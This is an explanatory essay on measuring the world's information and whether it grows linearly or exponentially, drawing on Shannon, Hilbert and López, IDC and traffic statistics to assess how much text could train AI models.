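# Is human information growing exponentially or linearly, and how much of it can train AI?

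## What is counted as information, and how to tell linear from exponential growth

People and machines store and send more digital data every year, and for decades the total has grown by a roughly constant percentage annually. From there it is a short step to the belief that humanity's information as a whole grows just as fast, and that artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn from human writing, will always have plenty more to read. That belief chains together three claims:

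1. The volume of digital data grows exponentially.
2. Therefore all human information grows exponentially.
3. Therefore the supply of text useful for training AI models grows exponentially.

The digital-tsunami misconception is that because digital data grows explosively, human information must grow as fast, and therefore useful training text must too. Either step could fail even if its premise is true, because human information could grow more slowly than digital data, and useful training text more slowly than human information.

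"Digital tsunami" is a popular image, not a technical term. In *The Amount of Information in the World*, a 2011 post on the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly called the flood of information a "long-term tsunami". Times Higher Education's review of *Too Big to Know* describes a "tsunami of data" from big science projects. In *The digital tsunami 2.0*, a business commentary, the phrase means the disruption of industries by smartphones, asset sharing and cheap money.

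Kelly, for example, infers growth in information from growth in technological capacity. Kelly's entry lists yearly capacity growth rates of 58% for computing, 28% for telecommunications and 23% for storage, then continues, "Information has been expanding at this rate for the past decade." It is unclear which of the three rates Kelly means.

### Bits, bytes and Shannon's measure

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, explained that a switch with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such switches store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states. Eight bits make a byte, which can represent any of 256 symbols, so a letter of plain English normally takes one byte on a disk. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, an exabyte is a billion gigabytes (10^18 bytes), and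 a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. One exabyte of plain English would be about 180 quadrillion words, or more than 20 million for every person alive.

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) points out that engineers use "bit" for two different things. One is the binary digit, a 0 or 1 held by hardware. The other is Shannon's bit, the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. Symbols that the receiver could have worked out anyway, such as most of the vowels in an English sentence, are redundant. They take up binary digits but carry no information in Shannon's sense.

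In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon later measured how redundant English is by having a reader guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, telling the reader the right letter after each miss. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the reader guessed 89 correctly. If we replace every correct guess with a dash and keep only the missed letters, someone who would make exactly the same guesses as the reader could fill in the dashes and recover the original. Prediction is therefore a form of compression, because the letters a predictor gets right don't need to be stored.

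Shannon calculated from the pattern of guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the reader knows the previous 100 letters or so. A random string of letters and spaces would carry about 4.8. Shannon called the irreducible amount the entropy of the source, and estimated that ordinary literary English is roughly 75% redundant.

Nobody can compute the entropy of a real file directly, but its compressed size gives an upper limit. In an interview for Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps*, Hilbert gave the example of a zip program that shrinks a 100-kilobyte document to 50 kilobytes. Further compression brings the size closer to the actual amount of information in the document. A better compressor lowers the limit. *Know Your Limits* (2025) cites 2.58 bits per byte for Wikipedia text with gzip, a standard compression program, and 0.85 with a language model.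 In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played Shannon's game with language models that could see up to about ten thousand preceding characters. On web text, the models' bits per character kept falling over that whole range as they saw more of the preceding text. So even for plain English, there is no settled figure for the information per letter.

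Growth rates can differ greatly depending on whether information is measured in binary digits or optimally compressed bits. Hilbert and López give the example of one megabyte of disk space filled with video. They suppose the video was uncompressed in 1986; by 2007, a standard method could compress it to a sixtieth of its size. Over those 21 years, the megabyte's capacity grew sixtyfold in optimally compressed bits but stayed the same in binary digits.

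Neither kind of bit measures the value of information. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and by his measure a page of random letters contains more information than a page of Shakespeare because its letters are harder to predict.

### Stock, flow, capacity and copies

Information can be measured as a stock, the amount that exists at a moment, or as a flow, the amount people add or send in a year. A library's books are a stock, and the books it acquires in a year are a flow. Stored data is a stock and broadcasting is a flow, so adding them together doesn't give a meaningful total.

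Another measure, storage capacity, is the amount of information that all devices and media could hold if full. In the first part of their article, Hilbert and López explain that they measured storage this way because no reliable statistics exist on how full the world's disks are. If the filled fraction stayed constant, content would grow at the same rate as capacity, but nobody has the data to check whether it did.

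For communication, an example with four imaginary internet subscribers illustrates the gap. Their connections could carry 10 megabits per second in total. Counting only the hours they spend online lowers the average to 0.5 megabits per second, and counting only the data actually transferred lowers it to 0.3. All three numbers are correct, though the largest is more than thirty times the smallest.

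Counting copies inflates totals even more. Hilbert and López compare their count with an earlier one from the University of California, Berkeley, which tried to include only original material. The Berkeley team estimated the world's original television programming in 2002 at 31 million hours, or 69 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte). Hilbert and López estimated that the world's television sets displayed 1,113,000 petabytes in 2000, roughly sixteen thousand times as much, mostly because many sets show the same programme.

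In principle, compression could determine which information is original. Hilbert and López imagine putting all the world's information on one disk and running a program that finds every repeated passage, in any file, and stores it only once. What remained would be the unique information, and its increase from one year to the next would be that year's new information. No such program exists, and even if one did, it would settle some cases only by definition, such as whether a rock song built from the same three chords as a thousand others counts as new.

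The amount of information measured also depends on the kind of content. Hilbert and López calculated that one minute of television is the informational equivalent of 7.75 million to 19 million written words. At 100,000 words per book, that is at least 77 books. After compression, a television set receives about 0.9 to 2.2 million bits per second, depending on the type of set, while a written word needs only 6.7 bits. Nearly all the television bits describe small changes of color and movement, and the people on the screen speak perhaps 150 words in that minute.

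A word spoken over the telephone takes about 750 times as many bits as a written one. If two friends switch from letters to phone calls, and then to video, they send far more bits but exchange much the same news. Hilbert and López consider it reasonable to assume that people think and speak about as much as they always have.

### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Let S₀ be the size of a stock at the start and S(t) its size t years later. Linear growth adds a constant amount, a, every year:

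S(t) = S₀ + a·t

Exponential growth adds a constant percentage, r, every year:

S(t) = S₀·(1 + r)^t

An exponentially growing stock doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, where r is its annual growth rate, no matter how large it is. Two imaginary archives, one growing exponentially and the other linearly, both start at 100 units and add 20 in the first year.

| Year | Linear archive | Added | Growth | Exponential archive | Added | Growth |
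|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | 100 | | |
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 20% | 120 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 140 | 20 | 16.7% | 144 | 24 | 20% |
| 3 | 160 | 20 | 14.3% | 172.8 | 28.8 | 20% |
| 4 | 180 | 20 | 12.5% | 207.4 | 34.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 11.1% | 248.8 | 41.5 | 20% |

A series grows linearly if the difference between each year's value and the next is constant, and exponentially if the ratio between them is constant. A plot on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, also shows which kind of growth it is. The exponential archive becomes a straight line, because log S(t) = log S₀ + t·log(1 + r). The linear archive becomes a curve that flattens, because its percentage growth rate falls every year even though it keeps adding the same amount.

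How the stock of writing grows depends on how the amount written each year changes. If people write the same amount every year, the stock grows linearly. If they write a fixed amount more each year than the year before, say because the number of writers rises steadily, the stock grows roughly with the square of time, which is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

After one year the two archives are identical, so a single period of growth is not enough to tell them apart. Hilbert and López took measurements for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007 because they consider three periods the minimum for seeing the shape of growth.

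The doubling formula can also be used to check popular claims. The Technium correctly reports that storage growth of 23% a year means doubling every 40 months. A paragraph later, when comparing the world's storage with human DNA, it has capacity doubling every year and a half, which is the rate for computing. TDAN's *The Growth of Digital Information*, an article for data managers, puts growth in the use of digital information at 96% a year, which means doubling about every twelve months. It also predicts that the existing information base will double in three to five years, or grow by 15% to 26% a year, so the two figures cannot describe the same quantity. The article repeats the claim that the last thirty years produced more information than the previous five thousand. Growth of only 2.4% a year is enough for that, because it doubles the total in about thirty years, and each doubling adds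 as much as everything that came before.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling, K:

S(t) = K / (1 + ((K − S₀)/S₀)·e^(−kt))

Here k is the growth rate when the archive is far below its ceiling. The actual rate is k·(1 − S/K), so it shrinks as the archive nears the ceiling. Below, the exponential archive continues beside a logistic one that also starts at 100. The logistic archive initially grows at almost 20% a year and has a ceiling of 10,000.

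| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 249 | 245 |
| 10 | 619 | 589 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 2,792 |
| 30 | 23,738 | 7,057 |
| 40 | 146,977 | 9,369 |

After ten years the two differ by 5%. Hilbert and López revised their estimate of the world's 2007 storage capacity by about that much, from 295 to 309 exabytes. With errors of that size, ten years of data would not be enough to tell whether growth has a ceiling, let alone where it is. Growth has to reach a ceiling eventually. An article on CMSWire, a trade site, cites a projection that within 200 years people will create more bits than there are atoms on the planet, which is a good reason to doubt that exponential growth will last that long.

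A total can also grow almost exponentially while one of its parts grows linearly. An archive might start with 10 units of text, growing by 1 unit a year, and 90 units of video, growing by 20% a year. After ten years it would hold 20 units of text and 557 of video. The whole archive would have grown by about 19% a year, and applying that rate to the text would give 58 units, nearly three times the actual amount.

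### Tokens, pretraining and loss

A language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. These pieces are called tokens. A common word is a single token, and a rare word is split into fragments. Scheibner and colleagues found averages of about 4.7 to 4.8 characters per token on English web text, a little less than a word with its space. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of text, predicts each token from the ones before it, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right token more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is Shannon's guessing game with a machine doing the guessing, and as *Compression Represents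 Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes, a model with a lower loss on some text can compress that text into fewer bits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor. OpenAI does not expect the loss to reach zero, and does not know how low it can go, because nobody knows the inherent entropy of the data. Fitted formulas called scaling laws relate loss to the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computing power.

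Developers measure training text in tokens, and the number of tokens per byte depends on what kind of data the bytes store. A minute of compressed digital television takes up about 16 megabytes. That much plain English text would supply more than three million tokens, while a transcript of the minute of television would supply fewer than two hundred.

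## How much information the world records and how fast that has grown

Because nobody can count the world's information file by file, researchers estimate how many devices of each kind exist, multiply by the capacity or output of a typical one, and add up the results. Their totals for the same year can differ several hundredfold, depending on whether they count capacity, original material or every copy.

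### Three ways of counting

Hilbert and López estimated the capacity of 60 technologies, from hard disks and memory cards to vinyl records, X-rays and newsprint. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, such as United Nations statistics on paper production and a historical inventory of hard disk drives. For each storage technology, they multiplied the number of devices by the hardware capacity of each, then adjusted for compression. For example, a million 40-gigabyte disks can hold 40 petabytes, but if the best compression available would halve the size of the files on them, they count as 20 petabytes.

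*How Much Information?* (2000), a Berkeley study led by Peter Lyman and Hal Varian, estimated that a year's original print, film, optical and magnetic content would fill about 1.5 exabytes, or 250 megabytes per person. Lyman and Varian started from the number of disks, tapes, films and sheets of paper manufactured, then estimated what share of that space holds original content. They marked questionable assumptions in the text with three question marks.

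SIMS's *How Much Information? 2003* (2003) repeated the count with data for 2002. It gives about 5 exabytes of new stored information, 92% of it on magnetic media, and almost 18 exabytes more in phone calls, broadcasts and internet traffic. Phone calls made up 17.3 of the 18 exabytes, an estimate that assumed people everywhere use the telephone as much as the French. Hilbert (2015), in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories*, points out that later data showed about 18 minutes of calls per line per day worldwide, compared with the French figure of 9.5. The estimate for phone calls may therefore be only about half the true amount.

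EMC, which makes data-storage systems, paid for the 2000 study. In the follow-up study, Lyman and Varian (2003) thank Microsoft Research, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and EMC.

SIMS put growth in new stored information at about 30% a year between 1999 and 2002. The totals in its tables, 3.2 exabytes for 1999 and 5.4 exabytes for 2002, imply only 19% a year. More than half of that increase comes from three media that the earlier study left out: MiniDV camcorder tapes, audio minidiscs and flash memory. Without them, growth drops to about 9% a year. The true rate was probably between 9% and 19%, since people were already using some of these media in 1999. New books came to 39 terabytes in both years, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2002 total.

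The market-research firm IDC uses a still broader measure. Its 2008 study defined the "digital universe" as information that people or machines create, capture or replicate in digital form, and put it at 281 exabytes for 2007. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* explains that IDC does not separate creating data from later transferring and viewing it, so a popular cat picture could count a million times. EMC sponsored the early IDC studies, and the disk maker Seagate sponsored the one that Datanami describes. Both companies sell storage, so large totals were good advertising for them. That doesn't make IDC's numbers wrong, but they are harder for outsiders to check than the inventory of 60 technologies. According to Hilbert, the 2008 study came with one page of notes on method, 52 listed sources and a mention of internal databases, while the inventory has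 an appendix of more than 300 pages.

Two comparisons from Hilbert show how little the totals mean without their definitions. For 2000, the Berkeley team's figure for unique information was about 4 exabytes, while the capacity to store and communicate information was about 1,200 exabytes, 300 times as much. For 2007, IDC's figure of 281 exabytes is close to the 295 exabytes that Hilbert and López first published, but only by coincidence. IDC counted a year's flow of information, including messages, in ordinary binary digits, while Hilbert and López measured the stock of storage space in compressed bits.

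### Storage capacity from 1986 to 2014

The capacity inventory has the longest consistent series. Hilbert's *Information Quantity* gives figures at seven-year intervals and extends them to 2014. The last three columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Year | Capacity (exabytes) | Added per year since the previous row | Multiplied by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.6 | | | |
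| 1993 | 16 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 30% |
| 2000 | 54 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 19% |
| 2007 | 309 | 36 | 5.7 | 28% |
| 2014 | 4,600 | 613 | 14.9 | 47% |

The amount of storage added each year (third column) rose more than three hundredfold, whereas linear growth would have kept it constant. If the world had kept adding storage at its 1986 to 1993 pace, total capacity in 2014 would have been about 56 exabytes.

If growth had been exponential, the last two columns would be constant, but they vary a good deal. Storage capacity grew far faster than linearly, though its growth rate was lower in the 1990s and rose suddenly after 2007.

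The published growth rates differ mostly because they cover different periods. The endpoints for 1986 to 2007 imply growth of just under 26% a year, close to the 25% that Hilbert and López report. Those for 1986 to 2014 imply 31%, which Hilbert describes as some 30%. The 23% that Kelly repeated on The Technium is too low for either period. At that rate, the 2.6 exabytes in 1986 would have grown to about 200 by 2007, a third less than the inventory shows.

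The entire rise from 25% to 30% comes from the final seven years, which are the weakest part of the series. For 2007 to 2014, Hilbert used a mix of estimates, including comparisons with two IDC studies that EMC sponsored, instead of repeating the full inventory. Had capacity kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached about 1.5 zettabytes in 2014, a third of Hilbert's figure. Some of the acceleration may well be real, but the series can't show how much, because the change of method could produce the same pattern.

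Hilbert and López found that other kinds of capacity grew at very different rates from 1986 to 2007. Broadcasting grew by about 7% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy, while two-way telecommunication grew by 28% and general-purpose computing by 61%. Because storage grew faster than broadcasting, it could hold a larger share of what people's devices communicated each year. All the world's storage, including paper and vinyl, could have held less than 1% of that year's total in 1986 and 16% in 2007.

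People's media consumption grew much more slowly than their disk capacity. Hilbert cites a study by Bohn and Short, which found that between 1980 and 2008 the hours Americans spent on media outside work rose by 2.6% a year, and the bytes they consumed by 5.4%.

### Data volumes and traffic up to 2026

IDC has continued its count, now called the Global DataSphere. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a 2026 presentation by IDC's chief executive, Larini, gives a rate of 6.9 petabytes per second for 2025 and forecasts 17.1 for 2029. These rates amount to 218 zettabytes over the whole of 2025 and 539 over 2029. IDC classes only a tenth of the data as original content.

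Earlier IDC figures can show whether growth has slowed. Scientific American reported 161 exabytes for 2006, EMC's *World's Data More Than Doubling Every Two Years* (2011) gave 1.8 zettabytes for 2011, and Datanami reported 33 zettabytes for 2018.

| Year | Data created and copied (zettabytes) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.16 | |
| 2011 | 1.8 | 62% |
| 2018 | 33 | 52% |
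| 2025 | 218 | 31% |
| 2029 (forecast) | 539 | 25% |

The annual growth rate has halved since the first period. IDC may not have counted the same devices in the same way for two decades, so the individual rates are rough. IEEE Spectrum's *Racing Toward Yottabyte Information*, a column by the energy researcher Vaclav Smil, gives an intermediate figure of 16 zettabytes in 2016. This fits the slowdown, since it implies growth of 55% a year from 2011 to 2016 and 44% a year from 2016 to 2018.

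The growth isn't linear, even though its percentage rate is falling. Between 2018 and 2025 the yearly volume rose by an average of 26 zettabytes a year, and IDC forecasts that it will rise by 80 zettabytes a year after that. Larini also expects a billion AI agents to increase it further.

Most of this data disappears almost at once. In 2006, everything people and machines created and copied would still have fitted into the available storage, which Scientific American put at 246 exabytes. By 2010, they were creating 35% more than the world could have stored, according to EMC (2010). The gap has since widened. IDC forecast that manufacturers would ship 42 zettabytes of storage over seven years, Datanami reported. If annual data volumes grew from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025, as IDC also forecast, people and machines would generate about 670 zettabytes over those seven years, and the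 new storage could hold about 6% of it.

Internet traffic is smaller and better documented. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, gathers estimates from its member countries. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025) puts 2025 traffic at 7.3 zettabytes over fixed broadband and 1.5 zettabytes over mobile networks. The total is about a twenty-fifth of IDC's DataSphere, so most of what IDC counts can't be traffic to and from internet users.

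Since 2021, ITU's figures show average growth of 16% a year for fixed traffic and 19% for mobile, which implies a total of about 4.8 zettabytes in 2021. For 2007, Hilbert used a figure of about 68 exabytes, based on work by mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and network-equipment maker Cisco. Between those two totals, traffic grew about 35% a year, twice the recent rate. The 2007 figure covers traffic on the internet's backbone and ITU's covers end users' traffic, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap in growth rates.

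The slowdown is easier to follow in mobile networks because the equipment maker Ericsson publishes quarterly figures. Fierce Network's *Ericsson predicts more FWA, uplink traffic as network demand transforms* reports that yearly traffic growth was above 80% seven years ago, fell below 20% by the first quarter of 2025, and recovered slightly to 22% in early 2026. *Mobile data traffic* (2025), from the Swiss communications regulator ComCom, shows the same decline from a peak of nearly 100% in 2018. Growth during the recovery was higher than Ericsson had expected, which Ericsson (2025) attributed to mainland China and India.

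Ericsson (2026) reports that the world's mobile networks carried 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026, again up 22% on the year. Monthly traffic rose by about 41 exabytes over that year, after rising by about 31 the year before. Ericsson's chart shows that it was just over 30 exabytes in mid-2019. Over these seven years traffic grew faster than a straight line but more slowly than an exponential curve. Ericsson expects 582 exabytes a month by the end of 2032, which is growth of about 16% a year.

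Video accounts for almost 80% of mobile traffic. On the one network where Ericsson measured consumer AI services, their share of traffic rose fivefold in 18 months, to 0.31%. Ericsson warns against assuming the same growth on other networks.

### Five exabytes every two days

In 2010 Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, told several audiences that humanity had created five exabytes of information between the dawn of civilization and 2003, and was now creating that much every two days. RJMetrics (2011), a data-analysis company, looked for the source of the claim and noted how popular it was with the press. Discover's *Information explosion & transparent society* was among the pieces that repeated it.

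Edgar (2010), in *Fact-checking the information exa-ggeration*, traced the figure to an older claim that five exabytes would hold every word humans have ever spoken. The linguistics blog Language Log had attacked that claim in 2003. The claim appears in the Berkeley study, in the last line of a table that SIMS included to help readers imagine the units. Many of the table's examples came from a Caltech web page.

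By chance, the study's main finding was also five exabytes, the amount of new information people stored in 2002. *Trying to Measure the Amount of Information That Humans Create* (Klinkenborg, 2003) put the two figures side by side in The New York Times two weeks after the study came out. Schmidt's version seems to have merged them, treating the amount stored in one year as the total for all history up to 2003.

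The study's own figures rule that out. SIMS estimated two to three exabytes of new information for 1999 and five for 2002, which together exceed Schmidt's total for all of civilization. The comparison with speech was also flawed. Boing Boing's *How many bytes to store all human speech, ever?* (2004) quotes a phonetician who calculated that storing all human speech as audio would take about eight thousand times as much space as five exabytes. The phonetician allowed that the claim might have meant text, though most languages have never had a written form.

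Schmidt's claim that people create five exabytes every two days was about right if copies are counted. TechRadar's *What's bigger than a petabyte?* reported IDC's estimate of 1.2 zettabytes for 2010, or 6.6 exabytes every two days. IDC's estimate includes copies, which the Berkeley team tried to leave out. If the Berkeley team's figure of five exabytes for 2002 had kept growing at their rate of 30% a year, people would have recorded about 41 exabytes of new information in 2010. That is five exabytes every six weeks, or about a twentieth of the rate Schmidt gave.

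### Growth rates that could not last

Some exaggerated growth figures come from arithmetic errors. Datanami gave the growth from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025 as a compound rate of 61% a year. The correct rate is 27%. At 61%, the total would have reached about 925 zettabytes. The mistake probably came from dividing the total increase, 430%, by seven, which gives the average yearly increase as a share of the 2018 volume and ignores compounding.

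Others mistake a brief burst for a permanent trend. In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko examined the available data and found that traffic was roughly doubling each year, though it had grown at close to the faster rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Over three years, traffic that doubles yearly grows eightfold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about two thousandfold, so a company that laid cable for the faster rate would have had far more than it needed.

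In 2008, IDC similarly projected that the digital universe would grow tenfold every five years. At that rate, the 281 exabytes of 2007 would have grown to about 1,100 zettabytes in 2025, five times what IDC now reports.

The physicist Melvin Vopson ran the curve much further. Vopson (2020), in *The Information Catastrophe*, starts from an IBM estimate that the world produces 2.5 quintillion bytes a day, or 7.3 × 10^21 bits a year. If production grows by a fraction f each year, the bits accumulated after n years are

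N(n) = (7.3 × 10^21 / f) · ((1 + f)^(n+1) − 1)

At 20% growth a year, the total number of bits would pass 10^50, roughly the number of atoms on Earth, after about 340 years. Power would run out sooner, because physics sets a minimum energy for writing or erasing a bit, known as Landauer's limit. After about 246 years, even perfectly efficient machines would need all the power humanity now uses. Vopson adds that bits would make up half the planet's mass after some 500 years, but this depends on a hypothesis that information has mass, which no experiment has confirmed.

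The starting figure of 0.9 zettabytes a year was already out of date. It came from a 2012 book, and IDC's count for 2018 was 33 zettabytes. But at 20% growth, a starting point 36 times higher brings the date forward by only about 20 years. The assumed growth rate matters far more. In Vopson's own alternative scenarios, the same event is 150 years away at 50% growth, 1,200 years at 5% and 6,000 years at 1%. If yearly production stopped growing, it would take about 10^28 years.

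Vopson concedes that the total could level off if population growth or the spread of technology does, and that the supply of power will limit production. The calculation doesn't help forecast growth over the next ten or twenty years.

In *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, Makarenko (2011) fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, to seven yearly data volumes for 2006 to 2012, the last of which was a forecast. Both fitted almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.9997 for the exponential and 0.9999 for the logistic. Makarenko preferred the logistic because unlimited growth is physically impossible. Its ceiling was 13.2 zettabytes a year, and it was projected to reach 90% of that by 2020. Both equations can be tested by extending them to later years and comparing the results with IDC's counts.

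| Year | Logistic curve (zettabytes) | Exponential curve (zettabytes) | IDC's count (zettabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 28 | 33 |
| 2025 | 13 | 480 | 218 |

The exponential curve fit the data well until 2018 and then overshot by more than a factor of two. The logistic curve was too low by a factor of three in 2018 and seventeen in 2025. Growth did slow, as Makarenko expected, but much later and at a much higher level.

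Makarenko also argued that people are the main source and consumers of digital data, and that their number will level off. Traffic between computers might add to the total, but Makarenko expected better compression and more selective storage to work against it. In the later forecast that Datanami reported, IDC expected connected devices such as sensors and cameras to generate 90 of the 175 zettabytes in 2025. A camera can record all day without anyone watching, so the number of people limits its output less than it limits how much humanity can say and write.

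## How the move from paper to digital exaggerated the growth

Digital data can grow even when people record nothing new. If a family copies its old videotapes onto a hard disk and throws the tapes away, it has the same recordings, but the world has more digital data. From the 1980s to the 2000s, people replaced paper, film and tape with digital media on a huge scale, so the growth rates of digital data in those decades partly reflect that switch.

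### Total growth and the digitised share

Let T be the total stock of stored information in any form, and s the digitised share, the fraction of it that is digital. The digital stock, D, is the product of the two:

D = T · s

Between a first year (0) and a later one (1), the growth factors multiply as well:

D₁/D₀ = (T₁/T₀) · (s₁/s₀)

Suppose an office has 1,000 files, ten of them on a computer. Ten years later it still has 1,000 files, all on the computer. Its digital stock has grown a hundredfold, or 58% a year, even though its total stock has not grown.

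In the inventory of the world's storage capacity, the total rose from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 309 in 2007, a factor of 119. Hilbert puts the digitised share at less than 1% in 1986, and Hilbert and López put it at 94% in 2007. If the share started at exactly 1%, it grew by a factor of 94, so

D₁/D₀ = 119 × 94 ≈ 11,200

That is growth of 56% a year over 21 years, compared with 25.5% for total storage. The true rate must be a little higher, because the digital share started below 1%. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion*, gives 57.6%, which implies a starting share of about 0.8%. In that case, the digital share and total storage both grew about 119-fold, so the switch to digital contributed as much to the growth of digital storage as the growth of total storage did.

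The table below splits the growth by period. The first three rows use Hilbert's rates for total and digital storage, and the last is calculated from the capacities and shares for 2007 and 2014. The middle column gives the growth rate of the share, not its change in percentage points.

| Period | Total storage (per year) | Digitised share (per year) | Digital storage (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
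| 1986–1993 | 29% | 23% | 59% |
| 1993–2000 | 19% | 33% | 59% |
| 2000–2007 | 28% | 21% | 55% |
| 2007–2014 | 47% | 1% | 48% |

Growth in total storage slowed from 29% to 19% a year in the 1990s, but digital storage kept growing at 59% a year because the switch to digital sped up. Figures for digital storage alone would not have shown the slowdown.

The extra growth had to end, because the digital share of storage cannot pass 100%. Going from 94% to 100% gives the digital stock a one-time increase of only 6%. Hilbert estimates that digital storage reached half of the total in 2002 and that analogue storage made up less than 0.5% by 2014. If digital storage had kept growing at 57.6% a year after 2007, it would have reached 7.0 zettabytes in 2014. Hilbert's estimate for that year is 4.6 zettabytes, even though total storage grew unusually fast over that period.

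Telephone and internet networks went through the same change earlier. Hilbert reports that two-way telecommunication was 20% digital in 1986, 69% in 1993 and 98% in 2000. From 1986 to 1993, digital traffic grew by 28.6% a year and total traffic by only 7.7%. From 2000 to 2007, when almost all traffic was already digital, digital traffic grew by 56.2% a year and total traffic by 55.7%. Broadcasting was only a quarter digital in 2007, so television and radio stations could quadruple digital broadcasting just by changing equipment.

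Correcting for the shift to digital more than halves the growth rate of storage, but the growth still isn't linear. At 25.5% a year, total capacity doubled about every three years.

Measured in bytes, most of what digital media replaced was videotape. Multiplying each year's total by its analogue share gives about 2.6 exabytes of analogue storage in 1986, 40 in 2000 and 19 in 2007. In *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information*, Hilbert (2014) found that analogue videotape, such as VHS cassettes, made up 72% of all storage capacity in 2000, nearly all of that year's analogue storage. Books, newsprint and printed advertising accounted for 0.33% of the world's storage in 1986 and 0.007% in 2007.

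The amount of print nevertheless rose over those years, from about 9 petabytes to 19, or 3.6% a year. In *Information Quantity*, Hilbert says paper use grows by some 15% a year. At that rate the 9 petabytes would have become about 170, so the 15% must describe a different period or quantity.

### More devices, better hardware and better compression

Hilbert also calculated how fast each of the inventory's three factors grew: the number of devices, the hardware capacity of each, and compression.

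| | Number of devices | Hardware per device | Compression | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All storage, 1986–2007 | 4.6% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 25.5% |
| All storage, 2000–2007 | −0.3% | −6.9% | 38.0% | 28.2% |
| Digital storage, 1986–2007 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| Digital storage, 2000–2007 | 7.3% | 33% | 8.4% | 54.7% |

The last column in each row is the product of the factors before it. In the first row, 1.046 × 1.080 × 1.110 is about 1.25. Better technology contributed roughly four times as much as additional devices.

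The switch from tape to disc also explains why hardware appears to get worse after 2000 in the second row. A VHS cassette holds uncompressed video, which takes up a lot of raw capacity, and the inventory counts that video as if the best software of 2007 had compressed it. A DVD has less raw capacity, but its video is already compressed. When households replaced cassettes with DVDs, average hardware capacity fell and average compression improved. Among digital devices alone, compression improved by only 8.4% a year in that period, so most of the 38% probably comes from the change of medium.

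The number of storage devices levelled off around 2000, at 22 or 23 per person, but capacity kept growing by 28% a year. Automatic backups and downloaded films can fill a disk twice as large without taking more of its owner's time, while writing twice as many words does take more time. Growth in capacity per device is therefore weak evidence of growth in writing.

### Why the share of text rose

Although the totals include the switch to digital, text could still have grown quickly within them. Hilbert divided the world's stored and communicated bits into text, images, audio and video, and found that text grew from 0.3% of the bits in two-way communication, such as phone calls, letters and internet traffic, in 1986 to almost 30% in 2007. The study's summary describes these figures as shares of the bits flowing through global information channels, but they leave out broadcasting, which carried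 far more bits and almost no text.

| Text as a share of | 1986 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way telecommunication | 0.3% | 27% |
| Storage capacity | 0.25% | 20% |
| Everything stored, broadcast and telecommunicated | 0.01% | 3.5% |

Text's share rose in the first row because the internet, which carried some text, overtook the telephone, which carried hardly any. In 1986, phone calls made up nearly all two-way communication. By 2007, the fixed-line internet carried 97% of the bits. Text fell from nearly three quarters of internet traffic in the late 1980s and early 1990s to 27% in 2007, while video rose from almost nothing to 54%. Like the rise in the digitised share, the switch from telephone to internet could happen only once, and text's share of two-way communication slipped from 29% in 2000 to 27% in 2007. Hilbert's data end in 2007, but video now makes up most mobile traffic.

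Hilbert's "text" category is also much broader than writing. It covers all letters and numbers in databases, documents and archives, including the contents of bank cards' chips and the financial and scientific records on company and university servers. Hilbert cites estimates that financial and credit card companies throw away 80–90% of the data they generate, most of it alphanumeric. Very little of that data would be worth reading or using to train a language model.

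A rough calculation shows that very little of this text can be original prose. A fifth of the 309 exabytes of storage in 2007 is 62 exabytes, enough for about 11 billion words for every person then alive at the inventory's rate of 6.7 bits per written word. Someone typing 40 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 500 years to write that many. The 62 exabytes must therefore be almost entirely machine records, copies and empty space.

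The 20% is uncertain because Hilbert had no good statistics on the contents of hard disks. The study assumes that servers hold the same mix of content as web traffic, and that personal computers hold the average of the mixes in web traffic and file-sharing traffic. Hilbert calls this choice questionable but defends it because there were far more sources on traffic than on disks.

### How much text is still on paper

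By Hilbert's count, 99.99% of the world's stored text was digital in 2007. That figure is a share of bytes, so much printed text could still have been left to scan. Printed books contain a great many words in very few bytes, and server logs and duplicate files can take up many times more bytes than a library.

To estimate how much text the world's books contain, we need the number of books, the amount of text in each, and the share already scanned.

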